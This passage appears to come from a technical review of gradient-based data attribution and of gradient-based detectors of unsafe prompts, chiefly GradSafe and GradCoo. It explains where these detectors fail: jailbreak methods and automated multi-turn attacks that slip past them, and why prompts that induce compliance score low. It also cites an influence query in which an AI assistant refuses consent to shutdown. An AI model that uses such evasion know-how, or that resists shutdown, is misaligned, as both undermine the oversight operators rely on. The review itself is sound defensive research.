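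Many of the sentences without the property were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues identified such cues by inspecting the results, but inspection can't prove that the sentences mattered. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a concurrent study that they cite, provides better evidence. It found that, across 15 grammatical phenomena, removing the most influential sentences without the target construction lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. A label-based test would have counted those influential sentences as errors because they lack the construction.

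Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. TrackStar did best here, closely followed by K-FAC, and both beat BM25. The contrast put BM25 at a disadvantage, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the country names to search for. BM25 did much better when it searched for the correct sentence alone.

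### Sentence fragments near the top

In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results for facts mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Of all the results, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these named one of the right entities but stated nothing about it.

Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to unit normalization, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. A text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Suppose these all have the same length and are at right angles to each other, and only the token naming the city matches the query. The cosine with the query is then 1/√4, or 0.5, for a fragment of four tokens, and 1/√25, or 0.2, for a sentence of 25 tokens, about the average length in this corpus. Without normalization, the dot product would be the same for both. The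 explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by repeating the search without normalization.

### More abstract links in larger models

The best evidence that gradient similarity tracks content comes from much larger models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied influence functions with the EKFAC approximation to four pretrained models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and for most queries searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text.

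One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the query, such as "continue existing", but had little or nothing to do with its subject. In the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely and asks why the crew has to leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. Both passages shared few words with the query but had a similar theme.

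The results for other queries changed with model size in the same way. For a word problem about selling hair clips, the smallest model's results included a legal text about the clips on an elevator, while the largest model's included worked mathematics. The researchers also removed surface cues from a piece of code by replacing its variable names with single letters. The smallest model's top passage only repeated those letters, but one of the largest model's top passages was the same search algorithm in another programming language.

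The translation test is the clearest evidence, because translating a query changes almost all of its tokens. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages that most influenced each of two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

Most of the other evidence rests on the researchers' reading of individual passages. They skipped passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because they suspected those passages were spurious. That filter would remove many surface matches, so the passages they show may make the models look more abstract than they are. Even the larger models were sensitive to word order. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", influential passages consistently mentioned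 the office before the name. When the researchers reversed the order of key phrases in artificial passages but kept the content the same, the influence dropped almost to zero.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that surface features drive influence scores, a description that fits its smallest model far better than its largest. They cite *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) as further evidence that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. That paper applied the same approximation to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and it attributes reasoning to procedural knowledge, meaning knowledge of how to do something. For factual questions, documents that supported the answer were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. So in large models too, a document can have high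 influence without stating the answer.

### Why the two kinds of study may disagree

Kim and colleagues say that the pretraining studies examine the influence of documents on a model's outputs rather than the gradients of fine-tuning examples. The stage of training is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, since Kim and colleagues found the same pattern at pretraining checkpoints as in finished assistants. A more likely reason is the difference in the texts. When a fine-tuning example has a one-letter answer, the loss covers little more than that letter, while the loss on a pretraining passage covers hundreds of tokens. A gradient can reflect a theme much more easily when the target text expresses it.

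Curvature may also matter. Kim and colleagues compared plain gradients, while Grosse and colleagues used EKFAC, whose curvature correction could well shrink a direction for "answer with one letter". In the smallest model, the top passages by plain dot product had no noticeable relation to the query, while those found with EKFAC at least shared words with it. K-FAC also beat plain cosine on grammar, which also suggests that curvature matters.

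Finally, Kim and colleagues used models of up to 13 billion parameters and measured what whole datasets have in common, whereas the most abstract matches came from the very top of a ranking in a model four times that size. Researchers could find out which of these differences matter by rerunning the format experiment with full-sentence answers, a curvature correction and a larger model, changing one at a time.

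### Testing a safety detector with format held fixed

Kim and colleagues advise researchers to test gradient methods on data in which task and format vary independently. For a safety detector, the data would vary harm instead of task. A team could write harmful and harmless answers on similar topics and of similar length, each in several formats, such as a numbered list, a paragraph and JSON. It would then build the detector's reference from harmful examples in one format and test the detector on answers in all the formats.

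Suppose the reference consists of harmful lists. Sharing the list format adds 0.4 to a text's score, and being harmful adds 0.1:

| Test text | Score |
|---|---|
| Harmful list | 0.5 |
| Harmless list | 0.4 |
| Harmful paragraph | 0.1 |
| Harmless paragraph | 0.0 |

On a benchmark where all the harmful texts are lists and all the harmless ones are paragraphs, this detector has a perfect AUPRC of 1. With equal numbers of harmful lists, harmless lists, harmful paragraphs and harmless paragraphs, its AUPRC is still about 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the detector ranks every harmless list above every harmful paragraph, so on those two groups alone its AUPRC is 0.31, well below chance.

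A team should therefore report results within each format as well as for the pairs where harm and format conflict. This detector scores 1 among lists and 1 among paragraphs, so it responds to harm, and a separate reference or threshold for each format might be enough to fix it. A detector that scored no better than chance within each format would not be detecting harm at all.

A classifier that uses only length, bullet points and other layout features would also be a useful baseline. If it does as well as the gradients on an existing benchmark, that benchmark can't show that the gradients detect harm. Some prompt detectors compute the loss on the same reply for every prompt, so the answer format is already constant. Tests of these detectors should instead vary the form of the prompt, for example by phrasing the same request as a question, a command or a piece of code.

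Another option, which Kim and colleagues suggest trying for data selection, is to rewrite all the data in one format before scoring it. But a model would still train on the original text, and the format of that text may affect its behaviour. For example, training on harmless lists could make a model more likely to give harmful answers in list form. A label-based test would count such lists as false alarms. Finding out whether they are false alarms would require retraining the model without them and comparing it with a model retrained without the same number of unflagged lists.

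## Which layers and parameters to compare

Gradient similarity also depends on which parameters the gradients cover. Kim and colleagues left out the embedding tables so that shared answer letters would affect the similarity less. Most researchers leave out much more, because full gradients are too large to store. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at half precision. Storing the gradients of a million training examples would therefore take 16 petabytes. Researchers often choose layers for convenience, but the choice can change which examples rank high.

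### What each layer compares

In a linear layer, gradient similarity is error similarity times activation similarity, and both factors mean something different at each depth.

At the output layer, the activation is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Two tokens have similar gradients there if their activations are similar and the model's predictions need the same correction, such as a higher probability for "B".

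The error at a middle layer has passed back through all the later layers and describes how this layer's output should change to improve the prediction. Two examples with different target tokens can have similar errors there if the same change to the output would improve both predictions.

The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary. It works like a linear layer whose input is 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token, so activation similarity is 1 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise. The dot product of two texts' embedding gradients is therefore the sum of the error similarities over all pairs of positions that hold the same token. It is zero if the texts have no tokens in common. For texts that share tokens, it also depends on context, because the errors have passed back through the whole network.

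Using every layer isn't a neutral choice either. With qₗ and gₗ for the parts of the two gradients that belong to layer l, the full cosine is

cos(q, g) = Σₗ (|qₗ| |gₗ| / |q| |g|) cos(qₗ, gₗ)

Layers with long gradients therefore count for more, whether or not they are informative. The layer-by-layer normalization that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested removes this weighting.

### The argument for word embeddings

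Many attribution methods used only the last layer until Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued for the word embeddings instead. Their reason is what they call the cancellation effect. If training examples push a parameter in opposite directions, it hardly moves, so it probably contributes little to what the model learns. But each push still adds a large positive or negative amount to the influence scores. They measure this for a set of weights W with a ratio:

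C(W) = Σₖ Σᵢ ηₖ |gᵢₖ| / Σₖ |Wₖ₊₁ − Wₖ|

gᵢₖ is the gradient of example i with respect to W at checkpoint k, and ηₖ is the learning rate. The numerator is the total distance the examples would move the weights if none of their updates cancelled, and the denominator is the distance the weights moved between checkpoints. Suppose two examples have gradients of 1 and −0.9 on one parameter, and the learning rate is 0.1. Separately they would move the parameter by 0.1 and 0.09, but together they move it by 0.01, so the ratio is 19.

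Yeh and colleagues first measured the ratio in a small network that sorts news articles into four topics. Outside its embeddings, the network has 102 bias parameters (constants added to a layer's output) and roughly 21,000 other weights. The biases had slightly more total gradient than the other weights but moved only a sixth as far.

They then tested each layer by retraining the model without the training examples that the layer's TracIn scores ranked as most helpful for a given test article, and measured the change in the model's prediction for the correct topic. If the scores are good, that prediction should fall. The table also shows the average cosine similarity between the gradients of different articles.

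| Layer | Average cosine | Cancellation ratio | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 |
| Second layer | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 |
| Third layer | 0.21 | 3,126 | +0.012 |
| Last layer | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 |
| All layers | – | 2,368 | −0.065 |

Later layers did worse and had a stronger common direction. The squared length of the common direction is about equal to the average cosine, so an average cosine of 0.23 implies a length of about 0.48, well above the lengths of 0.19 to 0.29 in the music models. Last-layer scores should therefore show more global influence, and Yeh and colleagues did find that the same training examples often ranked highest for different test examples.

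The results were similar for BERT. On a dataset of toxic comments, where the test took 48,000 fine-tuning runs, removing the examples that word-embedding scores ranked as most helpful lowered the prediction by 0.100, compared with 0.013 for last-layer scores. On news articles, the figures were 0.166 and 0.021. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a version of the word-embedding score that kept only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text lowered the prediction by 0.198, while last-layer scores had no useful effect.

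Some of this success comes from word overlap. Yeh and colleagues also tried a score that replaces the last layer's activation similarity with a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. It lowered the prediction by 0.067 on toxic comments, much more than the last layer did, but had almost no effect on MNLI, where a single "not" can reverse the answer. Embedding gradients can distinguish between uses of "not". The gradients for the word had a similarity of 0.34 when two sentences both used it as an ordinary negation, and −0.05 when one used it in the phrase "not only".

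To test texts with few words in common, the researchers searched only the 5,000 training comments that overlapped least with each query. The prediction fell by 0.018 with embedding scores and by 0.006 with last-layer scores. The effect disappeared when they left out common tokens, including BERT's start and end markers. BERT adds these markers to every text, so their gradients can capture similarity in meaning between texts that share no words.

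All the TracIn scores in this comparison were dot products, and Yeh and colleagues suspected that the size of the training example's error dominated the last-layer rankings. Cosine similarity might have fixed much of this problem without changing the layer, but they didn't test it. They also tested only classifiers, and say that their analysis may not apply to models that generate text.

### The argument for middle layers

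In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested layer choice for data cleaning on larger models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They used eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and flipped 20% of the training labels.

They fine-tuned each model on up to 4,500 noisy examples, scored every example by its influence on 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, and fine-tuned again. They repeated this with ten random seeds. They computed the scores from one part of the model at a time, which was either the embeddings, a quarter of the attention layers, or the classification head (the output layer). The table shows how often the scores from each part led to a more accurate model than the scores from the other parts, when influence was measured with cosine similarity.

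| Part of the model | RoBERTa-Large | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| First quarter | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Third quarter | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Last quarter | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Classification head | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The classification head did worst in all four models, which agrees with Yeh and colleagues. But the embeddings were rarely the best choice, and the best quarter varied from model to model. Vitel and Chhabra recommend middle attention layers, but "somewhere between the embeddings and the head" would summarize these figures more accurately.

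The cancellation ratio didn't predict which layers would work. Its correlation with accuracy after retraining was between −0.4 and 0.3, depending on the model and method. Vitel and Chhabra also prove that parameters with high cancellation can widen the gap between the scores of a mislabelled and a clean example. The proof shows that this happens for some validation example, but not that it is typical. The idea is still sensible, because a mislabelled example and a clean one often push a parameter in opposite directions. These pushes cancel during training, but their opposite signs distinguish the two examples. A more general problem with the ratio is that heavy cancellation is normal in a well-trained model, because the gradients of all the training examples balance out at a minimum of the loss.

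Yeh and colleagues looked for the few examples behind one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for examples that harm the model overall. Vitel and Chhabra also kept the embeddings frozen and trained only small adapters, so the data couldn't affect their models through the embeddings. The frozen embeddings may not explain the disagreement, since Yeh and colleagues also froze them in their test with little word overlap, and embedding scores still beat last-layer scores.

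### Combining scores by rank or by vote

How researchers combine the scores can matter more than the layer. The usual method averages a training example's scores over all validation examples, and a few very large scores can dominate the average. Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives, both of which ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong:

- Rank: each validation example ranks all the training examples in each layer, and the ranks are added up.
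- Vote: each validation example gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest, and so on down to zero. The examples with the most votes are removed.

The next table gives Mistral's accuracy with TracIn scores, averaged over the eight datasets. Removing 30% of the examples at random gave 73.6%. Removing all the mislabeled examples plus some random clean ones gave 81.9%.

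| Part of the model | Averaged scores | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| First quarter | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| Second quarter | 73.3% | 78.2% |
| Classification head | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| All layers | 70.2% | 78.3% |

The classification head did worse than random removal when scores were averaged, but came within a point of the best part of the model when averaging was replaced with voting. The last layer therefore contained most of the necessary information, which averaging had hidden. Some of the gain may come from dropping the wrongly predicted validation examples, a change made at the same time as the switch to voting. Voting worsened the results for cosine scores on Mistral, so it isn't a general solution.

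These experiments tested whether layers can be used to find wrong labels. Vitel and Chhabra did not test harmful content, which can be fluent and correctly labelled. One of their additional experiments suggests that the best layer depends on the target. Using sets of grammar and mathematics instructions, they checked whether training examples from the same category as the query ranked high. Early layers did poorly, and the best results generally came from around layers 20 to 24. In Mistral, most of these layers are in the third quarter, which won only 37% of its cosine comparisons in the wrong-label experiments.

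### Selecting components or projecting the whole gradient

Hinterleitner and colleagues divided their model into 113 weight matrices and tested which ones have gradients that best match a rewritten text with its original. They used the paraphrase test described earlier and its harder version, in which the model itself wrote the response.

The paraphrases could be matched using the gradient of almost any component. Even the attention key matrices, which did worst, averaged 91.6%. On the harder test, where guessing scores 20%, the full gradient scored 21.8%. Single components averaged from 19.8% for attention value matrices to 25.6% for one type of matrix in the feed-forward layers (the layers between the attention layers). Embeddings scored 23.1%.

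The researchers then built a subset by repeatedly adding the component that raised accuracy most. This takes little compute, because the dot product of a subset is the sum of its components' dot products, which need computing only once. The best subsets reached 99.8% accuracy on paraphrases, with less than 5% of the parameters, and about 36% on the harder test.

Random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarity scores on the paraphrases almost perfectly, even at 1% of the original size, and therefore reproduced its accuracy too. Projection preserves whatever the full gradient measures, including the parts that don't help, while selecting layers or parameters can leave those parts out.

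Selection took about four hours, while the projections took more than 900 hours. The gap would be smaller in normal use, because one percent of this model's gradient is still 12 million numbers, far more than LESS or TrackStar keeps.

The results partly contradict those of Vitel and Chhabra. On the harder test, the first and last layers did best and the middle layers worst. The attention value matrices were no better than guessing, but Vitel and Chhabra found the most wrong labels with adapters attached to those matrices. The two studies used different models and different kinds of gradient, so the difference in task may not be the only reason their results differ. Still, a component that is good at finding wrong labels is not necessarily good at finding the source of a text.

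### What compression discards

Random projection does not favour any direction, but it adds noise. Projecting to k numbers typically changes a cosine by about 1/√k, or 0.011 for the 8,192 numbers that LESS keeps. This hardly matters when comparing two examples, but among a million unrelated candidates, the largest upward error would be about 0.05. That could be enough to rank an unrelated candidate above a relevant example whose true cosine is small.

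Adapter gradients discard most directions from the start. A LoRA (low-rank) adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and an adapter of rank 8, this replaces nearly 17 million gradient entries with about 65,000. Ignoring a constant factor, the two gradients are

for B: e (Aa)ᵀ

for A: (Bᵀe) aᵀ

B's gradient keeps the whole error e but reduces the activation a to eight numbers, and A's gradient does the reverse. Training usually starts with B at zero, which makes A's gradient zero too, so before training only B's gradient can be compared, and it reflects activations only through the random matrix A. Vitel and Chhabra detected the largest number of wrong labels using B's gradient on the value matrices. This makes sense if wrong labels mainly affect the error, though Vitel and Chhabra didn't test that explanation.

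The placement of the adapters also determines which layers are compared. Vitel and Chhabra attached them only to the attention query and value matrices, so their scores leave out the feed-forward layers. Adapter gradients can still carry information about harm. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) used LESS to search two pools of 10,000 chat examples, each with 66 toxic ones. LESS reached an AUPRC of 0.66 on one pool and 0.76 on the other, while random ranking would score less than 0.01.

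Kachler and colleagues also trained a small text encoder to predict the adapter-gradient cosines directly, leaving out the output layer and the embeddings, which they found noisy. The encoder came close to LESS on the same pools, with 0.65 and 0.71, and scored examples much faster. But it doesn't compute a gradient for new text, and its performance drops significantly on kinds of data it wasn't trained on, which is a serious drawback for a detector that has to recognize new attacks.

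In September 2026, Heo and colleagues reduced gradients to one bit per number. Their method works on each weight matrix separately:

1. It keeps the directions in which the loss curves most, according to the EKFAC approximation, and rescales them to correct for curvature.
2. Within these, it finds the directions that account for most of the size of the training gradients.
3. It stores only the sign of each remaining number, plus one average size for the whole matrix.

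For example, it would store (3, −1, 2, −2) as four signs and the number 2, and read it back as (2, −2, 2, −2). The query's gradient keeps its full precision. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this shrinks a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes.

With the same number of coordinates, rankings from one-bit storage, which drops the exact sizes, matched the uncompressed rankings about as well as those from 16-bit storage. On GPT-2, the method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 kilobytes per example than the other compression methods did with 1,536. Retraining larger models would have taken too much compute, so for those Heo and colleagues could only check agreement with uncompressed EKFAC scores.

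The discarded directions are a bigger concern for safety. The method chooses directions that minimize the average error over the training set, so a hundred harmful examples among a million hardly affect the choice. If their gradients share a direction that is rare elsewhere, compression could remove it while the overall rankings still look accurate. A team could check this by separately measuring the method's error on known harmful examples. Wang and colleagues found that keeping only high-curvature directions made their predictions of retraining worse, although the GPT-2 results suggest the drop in accuracy can be small.

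### Choosing a layer for a detector

No layer was best in all of these experiments, so a safety team has to choose one by testing layers on the model it plans to use, with examples of the harm it wants to find. The detector's accuracy on those examples can easily be higher than its accuracy on new ones. Hinterleitner and colleagues chose components using the same 988 examples they used to report their results. If all 113 components had given independent random answers, the best would still have scored about 23%, and a search that keeps adding components has many more chances to find a high score by luck. Their accuracy of 36% is probably too high to be luck alone, but some of the gain might disappear on new examples.

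The risk is greater when harmful examples are scarce. Suppose 100 components all have a true AUPRC of 0.70, and having few harmful examples gives each measurement a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the best component will appear to score about 0.83. The same problem affects methods that select smaller pieces, such as GradSafe, a prompt detector that selects individual slices of weight matrices.

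It is safer to fix a short list of options in advance, such as each quarter of the model, or all layers with each normalized separately. The team can then choose among them using one set of labelled examples and test the chosen detector once on another set, ideally with harmful examples from a different source. Both sets should include harmful and harmless texts in the same formats. Otherwise the selection may favour a layer that responds to format. The output layer could be one, because its error directly reflects the target tokens.

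Even a separate test set doesn't help if the layers were chosen using information that won't be available in practice. On Llama 1B, no layer group beat random removal when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores. They then took the two layers that had found the most wrong labels and combined their cosine scores by vote, which did beat random removal. They measured accuracy on separate test data, but they could identify the two layers only because they had flipped the labels themselves.

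## Flagging unsafe prompts by their gradients

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the use of gradients to flag unsafe prompts. It follows every prompt with the reply "Sure", as if the model had begun to comply, and compares the gradient of the loss on that reply with the gradients of known unsafe prompts. Using only four example prompts, it outperformed Llama Guard, a classifier fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses.

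### From four prompts to a score

The original version uses the 7-billion-parameter chat model of Llama 2, which has had safety training. One unsafe reference prompt asks for fake news. The other asks for pornography using a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training. The two safe prompts ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. GradSafe then works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss on "Sure" after each of the four prompts.
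2. It cuts each weight matrix's gradient into rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices.
3. For each slice, it averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts. This average is the unsafe reference.
4. It measures each prompt's cosine with the reference, then subtracts the safe prompts' average cosine from the unsafe prompts' average.
5. It keeps the slices where this gap is above 1, which are 11.8% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns.
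6. For a new prompt, it computes the cosine with the reference in every kept slice and averages the results. It flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold, which Xie and colleagues set at 0.25.

The gap threshold is strict because a cosine can't exceed 1, so a gap above 1 means that the safe prompts' average cosine is negative. In the kept slices, making "Sure" more likely after the cake request therefore moves the parameters in a partly opposite direction to making it more likely after the fake news request.

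A threshold of 0.5 would be nearly meaningless, because each unsafe prompt's gradient is included in the average it is compared with. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their average, so even four unrelated gradients would produce a gap of about 0.71. More than half of the rows and nearly three quarters of the columns have a gap above 0.5.

The factorization from the first section suggests where the negative cosines come from. For a single token, row i of a layer's gradient is the activation multiplied by entry i of the error. The cosine between two prompts' rows is the cosine of their activations, with the sign flipped if their errors have opposite signs in that entry. Columns work the same way, with activation and error swapped. This is only approximate for real gradients, which sum the contributions of many tokens.

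### The 2024 results

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on two sets of prompts. ToxicChat contains prompts that users sent to a public chatbot in the spring of 2023, and 366 of the 5,083 prompts in its test set are unsafe. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as "How do I whittle a knife?" The table gives AUPRC. A random ranking would score about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.44 on XSTest, so scores are not comparable across the two columns.

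| Detector | ToxicChat | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |

Llama Guard is also built on Llama 2 7B, so GradSafe's lead doesn't come from a larger model. GPT-4 gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so it has no AUPRC. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was slightly higher than GradSafe's on XSTest (0.921 against 0.900) but lower on ToxicChat (0.604 against 0.707).

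When labelled prompts are available, a logistic regression can learn how much weight to give each slice. This raised the AUPRC on ToxicChat to 0.816.

Without slice selection, GradSafe scored only 0.633 on ToxicChat, about the same as Llama Guard. But this version also drops the equal weight that GradSafe normally gives each selected slice. It takes one cosine over the whole gradient, so parts of the model with larger gradients count for more. Averaging the cosines of all 2.5 million slices would show how much of the gain comes from selection alone, but Xie and colleagues don't report that test.

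The choice of unsafe reference prompts also matters. With random pairs from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042. Using all ten raised it to 0.932. Changing the safe prompts made almost no difference.

### Harm or refusal

Xie and colleagues ran other ablations that suggest what the score responds to. They changed the reply, and then replaced the chat model with the pretrained Llama 2, which has had no safety training.

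| Model | Reply | AUPRC on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | "Sure" | 0.936 |
| Chat | "I'm Sorry" | 0.914 |
| Chat | "I" | 0.687 |
| Pretrained | "Sure" | 0.574 |

A likely explanation is that the detector mostly picks up the model's learned refusal rather than harm itself. A model that is about to refuse gives "Sure" a low probability and the opening words of a refusal a high one. Reducing the loss on "Sure" then requires much the same correction whatever the topic, a shift from refusal toward compliance. A harmless prompt doesn't need that correction. "I'm Sorry" also separates refusing from complying, while "I" could begin either. The pretrained model, which has not learned to refuse, had a score not far above chance.

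This is an inference. Xie and colleagues similarly propose that the shared gradient pattern arises because "Sure" works against the model's safety training, but they did not test harm and refusal separately. The pretrained model also differs from the chat model in more than safety, since it has never learned to follow instructions.

The results of *SoK* (2025), a later comparison of safety filters, fit the refusal reading. *SoK* ran 1,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet against Llama 3 8B, and 78 succeeded with no filter. GradSafe flagged 401 of the prompts, but 77 still succeeded, so nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. If its flags had been unrelated to the model's refusals, blocking 40% of the prompts would have stopped about 31 of the 78 successful attacks. Llama Guard flagged a similar number, 437, and reduced the successes to 62.

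GradSafe's score doesn't simply measure whether the model will refuse a prompt. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) lists several prompts that Llama 2 refuses but GradSafe didn't flag, including a question about hiding a camera in a sister's room. GradSafe also flagged harmless questions about buying scissors and about how the US tax authority handles fraud. Chiniya and colleagues suggest that the word "fraud" overlaps with the vocabulary of the unsafe reference prompts.

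A direct test would separate harm from refusal by using harmless prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. A useful baseline would be the probability the model assigns to common opening words of a refusal. Computing this takes one forward pass and no gradients, so if it worked as well as GradSafe, the gradients would add little.

If the refusal reading is right, a detector of this kind misses the unsafe prompts that its model fails to recognize. *Prefix Probing* (2025) likewise states that any method relying on the protected model's internals is limited by how well that model can tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. A prompt that gets the model to comply may then also get a low score, so the detector would be weakest against the attacks that matter most.

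### Ignoring the sign of the gradient

*Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, February 2025) argues that GradSafe's cosine has a "directional bias". When two gradients are large in the same parameters but have opposite signs there, their cosine similarity is low. The paper's detector, GradCoo, ignores the signs.

GradCoo uses the same four reference prompts and the reply "Sure". It divides the gradient by model component, such as an attention head, scales each part by its standard deviation and replaces every entry with its absolute value. For each component, let u be the dot product of the new prompt's gradient with the unsafe reference, and s its dot product with the safe reference. The component's score is

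u / (u + s)

The prompt's score is the average over all components. GradCoo reached an AUPRC of 0.789 on ToxicChat and 0.955 on XSTest, which is 0.034 and 0.019 higher than GradSafe.

Taking absolute values discards the direction in which each parameter should change. The gradients (3, −1) and (−3, 1) have a cosine of −1, but their absolute values are identical. Treating them as similar would be a serious error in attribution, because training on one example would undo the effect of training on the other. A detector only needs a pattern that separates safe from unsafe prompts, and GradCoo uses the pattern of which parameters the loss is most sensitive to.

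To support their claim of directional bias, Yang and colleagues ran an ablation without the absolute values, and the AUPRC on XSTest fell to 0.575. But the formula can rank prompts in the wrong order when dot products are negative. With u = 3 and s = −2, the score is 3. With u = 3 and s = −4, it is −3, so the prompt that is less like the safe reference gets the lower score. The ablation therefore shows that this formula needs positive numbers, but it doesn't show that signs are harmful. GradSafe keeps the signs and scored 0.936 on the same prompts.

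GradCoo's score varied little across six different compliant replies, from 0.940 to 0.960. GradCoo also did better than asking the same model whether a prompt was safe, with F1 scores 11% to 33% higher on versions of Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters. On Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, the gain was not significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to produce distinct gradients for safe and unsafe prompts. Weaker refusal training could also make the gradients less distinct.

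### False alarms on newer models

To reduce false positives, Chiniya and colleagues' detector flags a prompt only if its gradients resemble the unsafe references with both "Sure" and "Sorry" as the reply. They report 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, but their figures support this only on XSTest, where the number of harmless prompts flagged fell from 32 to 15 out of 250. On ToxicChat it rose from 79 to 129 out of 4,717. The share of unsafe prompts caught also fell on XSTest, from 95% to 91%, and rose on ToxicChat, from 66% to 73%, so much of the difference between the detectors could come from where the thresholds were set.

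They also tested the detector with newer models. The published percentages for ToxicChat are consistent with a sample of 500 prompts, 182 of them unsafe. On that sample, the detector flagged about 12% of the harmless prompts with both Llama 2 and Llama 3.2 3B, but it caught 85% of the unsafe prompts with Llama 2 and only 69% with Llama 3.2. With three Qwen3 models, it flagged 20% to 24% of the harmless prompts. The method also works with newer models, but none of them performed as well as Llama 2 on this sample.

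*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026), written with one of GradSafe's original authors, gives the method a harder test by applying it to real conversations, using Llama 3.1 8B. The 537 unsafe conversations were jailbreaks that people had written to span several turns. Sheta and Masoudi scored the user's messages in overlapping groups of up to three and gave each conversation its highest score. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random unsafe conversation scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 for guessing).

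GradSafe scored 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by an AI model, but only 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. A threshold that flagged 9% of the AI-written conversations flagged 91% of the real ones.

Length could explain part of this, because the artificial conversations were mostly two turns long and a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high score. But it can't explain all of it, because the false-alarm rate on real conversations was also 91% when Sheta and Masoudi joined all of a user's messages and scored them once. Some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or other hostile-looking text, so a few of the alarms may have been reasonable.

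Scoring each message separately worked best, with a ROC-AUC of 0.81. This version caught 51% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 10% of the real harmless conversations. Sheta and Masoudi think adding harmless messages dilutes the unsafe signal. On Qwen2.5 7B, however, joining all the messages worked best, and no version had a ROC-AUC above 0.59.

They also tried to remove what harmless and unsafe conversations have in common, much like removing the common direction from a reference. In a small test with 120 conversations of each kind, removing directions estimated from harmless conversations lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.78 to 0.70. Those directions evidently also carried information about the attacks, so we can't assume this correction helps without testing it.

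### Attacks and deliberate evasion

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that GradSafe caught nearly all the prompts from some jailbreak methods and none from others. They attribute the difference to GradSafe's reliance on prompts for which a reply beginning with "Sure" makes sense.

Sheta and Masoudi examined 149 automated multi-turn attacks that had succeeded against Llama 3.1. When GradSafe scored each message separately, it could not distinguish the attacks from ordinary conversations (ROC-AUC 0.50). When it scored longer stretches, the attacks scored lower than ordinary conversations. This is what we would expect if GradSafe detects refusal, because the model had not refused in these conversations. But the user's messages may also have contained little visible harm, and any detector that uses only those messages would then perform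 poorly. Llama Guard 3 performed even worse than GradSafe on these attacks.

Xin and colleagues reported that GradSafe caught 97% of the prompts from the same attack method. They included failed attempts, used different target models, and didn't compare the attacks with real conversations. The two results therefore don't directly conflict, but they show how much a detection rate depends on the threshold and on which attacks researchers include.

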